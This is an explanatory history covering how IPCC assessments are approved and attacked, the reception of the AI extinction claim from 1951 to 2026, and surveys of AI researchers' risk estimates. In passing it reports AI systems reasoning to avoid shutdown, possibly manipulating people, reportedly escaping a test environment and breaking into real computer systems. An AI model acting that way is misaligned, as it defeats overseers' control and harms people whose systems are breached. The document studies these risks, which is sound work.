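The Reagan administration may have hoped the IPCC would slow climate action, but the panel's first report, in 1990, prepared the way for the UN climate treaty of 1992. A blog post by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, calls the treaty an unintended consequence of American support for the panel.

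### How governments approve a summary line by line

The IPCC does no research of its own. Governments choose the subjects of its reports and nominate authors, who are mostly unpaid university and government scientists. The reports may inform policy but may not recommend any, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The IPCC* (2008). Outside experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and the authors must answer every comment in writing. Governments then accept the long chapters without debating their wording.

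Government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers one sentence at a time, in a meeting that lasts about a week and often runs through the last night. The chairs display each sentence of the draft, and any delegation can object to it. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend and can refuse a change that contradicts the evidence. When delegates can't agree, a smaller group leaves to work on the wording and brings back a new version. Every sentence needs consensus to pass, although a government may record its disagreement in a footnote.

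Delegates can therefore remove a true statement more easily than they can insert a false one. In 2014 the economist Robert Stavins, a lead author, complained publicly about how governments had approved a section on international cooperation. He said they had insisted on deleting anything that made any one of them uncomfortable, and that nearly three-quarters of the text had been removed. The full chapter kept the deleted material, but few ministers read full chapters. The approval process does, however, give the scientists a document that Saudi Arabia and the United States have both agreed to, sentence by sentence. No academy report has that kind of agreement, which is one reason proposals for an international AI panel so often take the IPCC as their model.

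### Organized doubt

Greenhouse warming now had institutional credibility, which gave fossil fuel companies a reason to attack it. In 1989 oil, coal, car and manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which lobbied against limits on emissions and told journalists and politicians that the science was too uncertain to justify them. But the coalition's own technical advisers wrote in a 1995 internal document that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was well established and could not be denied, as Andrew Revkin reported in the New York Times in 2009. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had projected warming of about 0.2°C per decade from the late 1970s onward, roughly what has happened.

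In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway trace much of the early opposition to a few physicists who had become prominent during the Cold War, including Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz. Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its research funding. Nierenberg, Seitz and the astronomer Robert Jastrow founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 to defend Star Wars, the program whose veterans later alarmed the asteroid astronomers at Los Alamos. In 1989 the institute turned to global warming, blamed most of it on the Sun and briefed the White House.

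The tobacco industry had shown that a company only has to keep a scientific argument going, not win it. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive had written in 1969. Reporters covering climate change who felt obliged to quote both sides gave doubters about as much space as the IPCC, even though later counts showed that nearly all published climate papers accepted human-caused warming.

Oreskes and Conway think the physicists were driven mainly by hostility to government regulation, which they saw as a step toward socialism, and less by money. That seems plausible for men who were already eminent and near the end of their careers. If they are right, disclosing who paid for a claim will not expose every bias. A bad motive also doesn't make an argument wrong. Richard Lindzen of MIT, a leading skeptic who was also a lead author for the IPCC, proposed that tropical clouds would act like the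 iris of an eye, letting out more heat as the Earth warmed. Other scientists tested this against satellite data and mostly found that the effect was weak or absent.

The campaign's effect is hard to judge. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol agreed that December. Many of those senators accepted the science. Doubt about the science probably made their vote easier to defend, but the cost of cutting emissions would have made a treaty difficult anyway.

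### The attack on Chapter 8

The most personal attack followed the IPCC's second report. Delegates meeting in Madrid in November 1995 argued at length over which adjective should describe the human influence on climate before agreeing that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". That conclusion rested mainly on Chapter 8, whose lead author was Ben Santer, a climate modeler at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. His group had compared the observed pattern of warming with the patterns expected from greenhouse gases, the Sun and natural variation.

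After Madrid, Santer edited the chapter to respond to comments from governments and reviewers. He also removed a closing summary because no other chapter had one. The Global Climate Coalition accused him of cutting passages about uncertainty. On June 12, 1996, Seitz wrote in the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Seitz had not taken part in the report or asked Santer for an explanation. Santer and about 40 other scientists replied that the IPCC's rules required authors to respond to comments and that the chapter still discussed uncertainty at length. The American Meteorological Society's leaders supported Santer in an open letter.

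The charge of corruption was false, but Santer spent much of the following year defending himself instead of doing research. Seitz had, however, found a weakness in the IPCC's procedures. Governments had agreed on the summary before the chapter beneath it was final, and IPCC officials told *Nature* that one purpose of the edits was to make the chapter and summary consistent. To an outsider, this could look as if politicians had dictated the science. Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider, who defended Santer, acknowledged that the rules did not say clearly when authors had to stop making changes. In 1999 the IPCC introduced review editors, who check independently that authors have dealt properly with comments. Assessors of any disputed risk can expect hostile readers to examine their procedures as closely as their findings.

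### Do assessments understate or overstate?

In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Oreskes and two colleagues examined opponents' claim that climate scientists tend to be alarmist by comparing earlier projections with what had happened since. They concluded that scientists had more often been too cautious. Sea level, for example, had risen faster than the IPCC's central projections, and Arctic sea ice had shrunk faster than most models predicted. In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because the scientists involved could not agree on how to calculate it. The IPCC stated the omission openly, but many readers took 59 centimeters as the worst case.

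Brysse and her colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and attributed it to scientific norms, under which researchers show their objectivity through restraint. Scientists lose standing with their colleagues for raising a false alarm, but usually not for understating a danger that everyone else understates too. Panels that need consensus add to the effect, because the members can all accept the part of an estimate that the most cautious member believes. Fear of attacks like the one on Santer may also have made authors more careful.

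This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the authors chose the examples, and one author had also written the best-known book about the doubters. Critics have their own examples, such as the IPCC's 2007 statement that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim came from an environmental group's report rather than a scientific paper, and at least one reviewer had questioned it. It was badly wrong, and the IPCC withdrew it in January 2010. Later that year, a review by the world's science academies found that the same volume contained some high-confidence statements with little evidence behind them.

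Some of the physical projections also ran high. In 1990 the IPCC expected about 0.3°C of warming per decade if emissions kept growing, but the world warmed by closer to 0.2°C. In its 2013 report the panel acknowledged that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than observers measured. Researchers have also spent years describing an extreme scenario, in which coal use grows enormously, as "business as usual". Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* in 2020, arguing that the scenario had become increasingly implausible.

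The errors seem to depend on the subject. Scientists' estimates tended to be too low where they left out a process they could not model, as with ice sheets. They tended to be too high where a chapter collected possible harms from sources of uneven quality, or where the result depended on guesses about future emissions. Their temperature projections were the most accurate. Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 model projections published since 1970 and found that 14 matched the observed warming after adjusting for differences between expected and actual emissions. Readers therefore cannot correct an assessment by assuming that the truth is worse, or better, than the panel found.

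### Can a government take credibility back?

In the United States, these assessments eventually gained legal force. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate them. It relied mainly on the science in reports by the IPCC, the National Research Council and a federal climate program. Industry groups sued, arguing that the agency had handed its judgment to outsiders. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2012, writing that the EPA did not have to "re-prove the existence of the atom" each time it faced a scientific question.

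The second Trump administration has undone much of this. In early 2025 it kept federal scientists away from an IPCC meeting in China and ended a contract that supported the panel's American co-chair. It then dismissed nearly 400 volunteer authors of the next national climate assessment. In July the Department of Energy released a report by five hand-picked skeptics, who argued that warming might do less economic harm than commonly believed. The EPA cited the report when proposing to revoke the 2009 finding. The National Academies responded in September that the evidence for the finding had grown stronger. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time, and President Trump ordered it to withdraw from the 1992 treaty and the IPCC. The EPA revoked its finding in February.

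The administration did all this without refuting the science. The EPA based its final decision mainly on a new reading of the Clean Air Act, under which the agency had never had the authority to regulate these gases. Opponents have challenged that reading in court. Each institution grants or withdraws credibility for itself, and Congress, though controlled by the president's own party, rejected most of his proposed cuts to climate research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the Mauna Loa observatory.

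The IPCC has continued without the United States government, its most powerful sponsor. In August 2025 it announced 664 authors for its seventh round of reports, including Americans nominated by a network of universities instead of their government. A more immediate problem was that the remaining governments, after several meetings, had still not agreed as of October 2025 on when the main reports should appear, because some did not want the findings ready in time for the next review of national climate pledges in 2028.

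## How the AI extinction claim was received from 1951 to 2026

Early climate scientists escaped ridicule partly because they were not predicting a disaster. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, came closer to predicting one, though half in jest. In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, he said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people do. Even if people kept it under control, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he said they would feel humbled as a species. He called the danger remote, "but not astronomically remote". In another talk from about that time, he said he expected machines to take control eventually, as people fear they will in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

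Turing described a loss of control rather than extinction, and his critics were more interested in whether a machine could think at all. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who debated him on the BBC in January 1952, had warned that the idea of thinking machines would erode religious belief and suit "certain political dogmas". Half a century later the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, still dismissed the passages about machines taking over as "comic-strip stuff". Turing's jokes about pigs, rats and intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs had made those passages easy to dismiss.

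I. J. Good, a statistician who broke German codes with Turing during the war, supplied the argument behind most later warnings. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

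Whether an intelligence explosion would occur depends on how much each redesign improves the machine, and Good assumed the gains would be large enough. If every redesign improves the machine by 50%, ten of them make it about 58 times as capable. If the first redesign improves it by 50% and each later one brings half the percentage gain of the one before, the machine never exceeds about 2.4 times its original ability.

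Good's paper opened by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine soon, and he did not mean it mainly as a warning. The filmmaker James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the famous passage nearly always leave out the condition about control. In 1998, at 82, Good changed his mind and wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. But he put this in a biographical note for an award ceremony where nobody read it aloud, and Barrat learned of it only after Good's death.

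### The first people to make it their job

By then a few younger people were starting to work on the problem. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence, nuclear war and nanotechnology among the things that might end humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had helped found the institute that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote in a draft book chapter that the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it (Yudkowsky, 2006). By 2010 the institute described its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from Good's intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

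Most AI researchers ignored all this, but some people responded with arguments. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to value human happiness, which they would recognize partly from smiling faces. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Hibbard's answer that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a person. The usual reply is that a machine could know the difference and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded, much as people who understand why evolution gave them a sex drive still use contraception. Today's language models are good at working out what people mean, so the dispute is now largely about whether they reliably act on it.

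The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with Yudkowsky about how quickly AI would improve. In a 2008 blog debate, which the institute later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he argued that progress comes from many small innovations that spread between firms, so a single machine was unlikely to outpace the whole economy. Yudkowsky thought a machine that could rewrite itself might do so, but neither had much data to support his view.

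Newspapers took the claim less seriously. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* describes how a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a Cambridge center for "extinction-level" risks. At least one British newspaper announced it as a "Terminator centre".

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2014 *Superintelligence*, a dense book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, became what The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called a curious bestseller. The book argued that a very capable AI system could have almost any goal, not necessarily a good one, and that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning that year, and Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

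The best-known reply came from Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google and then ran research at the Chinese company Baidu. He told a reporter for Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Fortune (2016), he was still using the comparison a year later, when he said he didn't object to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

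Ng gave an argument for this remark, though people usually remember it as a joke. He said AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but he could not see how to work on that productively now. As evidence that human-level AI was far off, he cited translation systems. They had processed nearly all the text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn in a quite different way, which researchers had yet to discover. He was right that machines needed far more text than people, but companies then built systems that translate very well by giving them still more text and computing power, so this gap turned out not to be much of a barrier.

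Other replies had less substance. *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a column on the website of the Boston public broadcaster GBH, called the danger "an Artificial Problem" and said nobody had yet made anything as intelligent as an amoeba. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to people who warned of an AI apocalypse, much as Senator Proxmire had given SETI a Golden Fleece Award. That fall President Obama joked to *Wired* that somebody should stay close to the power cord, a remedy Turing had already considered in 1951.

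In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) took Bostrom seriously but thought he was wrong to suggest delay. Agar distinguished unsolved problems that we can reasonably expect to solve from those we can't, and put the control of superintelligence in the first group. Whether his objection holds depends on how the safety research is going.

Some of the scientists who declined to act thought the danger was real. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, thought the technology was decades away and was pessimistic about how governments would use it. When Bostrom asked him at a meeting why he continued the research, he answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", The New Yorker reported.

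### From laughter to a declaration

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than a thousand people signed it within days, but no laboratory paused.

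Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. He wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" halt and wrote that otherwise "literally everyone on Earth will die" (Fox News, *White House responds to concerns about AI development*). On March 30 the Fox correspondent Peter Doocy read those words to President Biden's press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she would agree "that does not sound good". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room. Jean-Pierre laughed too, mentioned a "comprehensive process" several times and thanked Doocy for the drama. The next reporter asked about an American journalist detained in Russia and apologized for turning to something "a little more serious".

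The reporters may have been laughing at Doocy's delivery as much as at the claim. Still, officials found it hard even to understand the warning. At a Senate hearing on May 16, Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

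Hinton had left Google at the start of that month so he could speak freely. He said he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did, which made him hard to dismiss as someone who didn't understand the technology. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

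Governments responded in milder terms. In October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it. On November 1, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The Bletchley Declaration raised the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions, but it did not use the word extinction or bind anyone to more than further talks. Advocates often cite it as the moment governments accepted the extinction claim, but the governments accepted a broader and less specific claim.

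### The argument that extinction is a distraction

On the day of the Bletchley meeting, Vice President Kamala Harris asked in a London speech whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his health care because of a faulty algorithm. Her question was a more polite version of the main objection to the one-sentence statement.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the same day as the statement. They accepted that recent progress might have raised the chance of a rogue AI wiping out humanity, but argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They thought most signers believed runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They said AI was already doing concentrated harm and would worsen inequality, and that a malicious person using AI could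 do anything a rogue AI might do, but earlier. They also warned that rules written for the distant danger might give more power to the companies whose leaders had signed.

Ryan Calo, a law professor, argued in Undark that money and attention are finite, and that the word "priority" in the statement implied this. He wrote that reducing bias, surveillance and job losses costs companies money, whereas "mitigating" extinction might take only a few workshops, white papers and donations. He also suspected that doomsaying was good marketing. Ng (2023) made a related point in *Existential Risk?*, published in his newsletter. He said that regulators who spend their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons, which no nuclear power had publicly considered allowing, are not spending it on privacy or antitrust.

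This argument depends on the premise that worry about extinction takes attention away from other harms instead of adding to worry about AI generally, which researchers have since tested. It also depends on extinction being remote, as Lazar and colleagues openly said. They asked why industry leaders who thought the next generation of systems might kill everyone did not shut down their data centers, which was a fair question in 2023. An employee who thinks the danger is a few years away can't use the same argument about urgency, but must still answer that question.

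Other critics said that extinction was very unlikely at any date. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most careful case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They argued that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, by hunting or consuming it, or by changing its environment, and that AI was doing none of these. People supply its electricity, chips and cables, so a superintelligent system would understand that it needed us, much as we need the plants that make oxygen. It would stop needing us only if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. They thought robotics was advancing too slowly for that to happen soon, and that each step toward it would be a "natural checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

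A checkpoint is useful only if people notice it and agree to stop, and companies that profit from automation have reasons to keep going. An AI that depends on people might also manipulate them. Richards and colleagues proposed training people to resist manipulation, as employers already do for phishing e-mails, but such training is a weak defense against an AI smarter than the people it targets. Their argument is a better reason to expect some warning than to expect safety.

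Richards and colleagues also compared the extinction argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else, however improbable. This objection works against anyone who relies on a tiny probability, but not against someone who puts the chance at one in ten. As an example, they said governments rightly spend little on asteroids because impacts are so rare. But astronomers had measured how rare impacts are, and governments did pay for a search once scientists showed that it would lower the risk cheaply. The comparison supports a modest program for AI, which Richards and colleagues accepted, since they favored some research and objected only to making extinction risk a top priority.

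The weakest popular objection was that every new technology sets off a moral panic. The investor Marc Andreessen argued this in an essay that Ng praised, and Ng added examples such as the claim that elevators caused brain fever. Such lists leave out technologies that did prove harmful, such as leaded gasoline and asbestos. Ng promised to talk to people who feared extinction and find out what he was missing. By October he had concluded that talk of extinction was vastly exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023).

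### Politicians turn away, and the warnings get blunter

For about two years after Bletchley, the claim lost influence with governments. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling superhuman systems, resigned. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That September, California's governor vetoed a bill that Hinton had supported. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers and be able to shut them down. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. At a summit in Paris three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

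Advocates responded by asking for stronger restrictions. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. In October the Future of Life Institute issued another statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The pause letter had called for six months, but this ban would have no fixed end date. More than 100,000 people eventually signed the statement, including Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, but no government adopted the ban.

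Ridicule also continued. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team with a letter that said "the world is in peril". Gizmodo made fun of a footnote that led to a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism". The letter was easy to mock because Sharma blamed a series of interconnected crises and did not say clearly what he feared from AI.

Lichtenberg reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They made the request after OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a test environment.

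### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years there and at OpenAI on the first and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely thought it might kill everyone before 2030, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

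According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought his colleagues' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under. He did not accuse them of faking it. They could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. This was an answer to Lazar and colleagues' 2023 question of why people who feared extinction kept their data centers running.

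The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two more Anthropic safety researchers backed Coxon's account. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a personal blog post, reported that the thread had 169 million views by September 13 and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had by then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that most people could die if companies built superintelligence without better alignment.

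Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. Sanders had long been hostile to the AI companies. Cruz's response was more surprising because he had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, although the remark did not commit him to any action.

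Nobody in the room seems to have laughed this time, but some writers were critical. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained about another doomsday post that left people anxious and unsure what to do. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was months away. Newport was more shocked by the replies from people who still worked at Anthropic.

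### Why did this warning spread?

Lichtenberg offers two explanations. The first is that Americans were already angry about AI. Polls showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of the year. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who belong to different parties and had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. By September, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity bills. The second explanation is a cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe, in which people repeated the warning because so many others already had.

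Anger over data centers can't fully explain the response to Coxon. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning against data centers and drew about a million views. The July letter appeared when most Americans already opposed a data center in their area, and its signers were far more senior than Coxon, but it drew no comparable response.

Earlier warnings did not say quite the same thing as Coxon's, although the case for a cascade relies heavily on the idea that they did. Leike's post, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, and the July letter asked for policy tools. Coxon said that the people building AI thought it might kill everyone, and he gave a date. His claim is much easier to repeat, and readers need no technical knowledge to find it alarming. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* points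 out that he also wrote only weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems.

Some luck was surely also involved in the spread of Coxon's thread in September 2026. In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose among 48 unknown songs. Some participants could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. These counts made popular songs more popular, and different songs became hits in different groups, although the best songs rarely did badly. X displays a similar count under every post, but there is no way to test whether the thread would take off a second time.

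Hubinger's reply probably influenced officials and reporters more than it helped the posts spread at first. Fortune (2026) carried a report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Hubinger did not reply until the following day. X counts views, including repeated ones, so the number of people was smaller. But his reply made it impossible to treat Coxon as one disaffected employee. Most likely, a clear message and some luck produced the huge audience, and the fight over data centers gave politicians in both parties a reason to respond.

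### What was law by December 2026

Very little of this had become law, and the laws that existed were mostly older than Coxon's post. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The dangers it covers include a model escaping its developer's control. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union has required makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025, and its guidance includes loss of control among those risks. None of these laws stops a company from building superintelligence.

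The funded program most like NASA's asteroid office is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models for dangerous abilities. It grew out of a £100 million government task force set up in 2023. The US government has a smaller center for similar work. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, the White House used national security powers, without a new law, to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

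By early December 2026, Congress had three major AI bills to consider and had passed none of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published on December 4 by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which comes close to what the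 company employees had asked for in July. Most of the act's measures would not start for 18 months. Democrats won both houses in November and take control of Congress in January 2027, but any of these bills would still need President Trump's signature.

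## What surveys of AI experts measure

Campaigners for laws like these often quote a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. The number comes from AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. How well it represents opinion in the field depends on how the questions were worded and what the researchers who didn't reply would have said.

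### Four questions, four answers

The early polls were small. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013, to which about 170 of the 550 people invited replied. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, gave an average chance of 24% that human-level machines would lead to an existential catastrophe. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers replied, and they gave an average of 8%.

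AI Impacts tried to survey the whole field. In 2022 it got 738 replies from authors at two leading machine learning conferences, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could find who had published the year before in any of six leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%.

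Nearly all the respondents answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. For one, they were told to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other question had three versions, assigned at random. In the basic version, respondents estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The second version named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and the third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic wording.

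| Question (2023) | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run result | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median estimate was 5% for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and 10% for the chance that it does so because humans lose control of it. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so no respondent gave contradictory answers, and the medians exaggerate the difference between the groups. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median is 5% when 47% of respondents answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. Chance could explain a difference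 of four percentage points between groups of this size.

Concern did not rise between the two surveys, even though ChatGPT and the one-sentence extinction statement appeared in that time. The mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad result fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. Their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task became earlier, moving from 2060 to 2047.

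### What newer surveys asked

AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024. Its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and they do not seem to have appeared since. The survey's most quoted figures therefore describe opinion in 2023, and most newer surveys have asked about something else.

For a March 2025 report, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading AI scientific society, surveyed 475 people. It found that 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered only one route to AGI, and a person can doubt that route and still think AGI would be dangerous, though the result is sometimes cited as reassurance.

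A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, concludes, "Our survey suggests not". AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%. Even with perfect samples, the two surveys could both be right. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity may worry more about misinformation, which she can already see, and will name misinformation if asked for only one worry.

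Opinion on policy may have moved further. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, only 35% told AI Impacts that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two surveys' questions differ too much to calculate a trend.

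MIT and the University of Queensland had 272 specialists from 37 countries rank AI risks by priority (MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, asked national security practitioners how likely an AI catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept to keep the United States ahead. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% gave a probability at or above their own limit. Asking both questions is useful because a probability alone doesn't show whether the person finds it tolerable.

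### Why the numbers move

The answer format can greatly change survey estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or about 750,000 times lower.

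AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. It argues that a researcher who means one in a million would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that those who have thought most about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. This is a fair reply, and the lightning example may have lowered the graduates' answers. But many people probably have no settled probability in mind until they are asked for one.

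AI researchers are also inconsistent about dates. When they were asked in which year machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, they gave a date about 17 years away. When they were asked for the probability by certain years, their answers implied 34 years. The combined forecast for this event was 2047, but it was 2116 for the automation of every occupation, which is nearly the same event. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the extinction question had a small effect compared with these gaps.

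Three of the four questions covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction. A future in which people survive comfortably but machines permanently make every important decision could count as severe disempowerment. AI Impacts chose the broader wording on purpose and concedes that respondents may have assigned only a low share of the probability to literal extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes news headlines that omitted the distinction and reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

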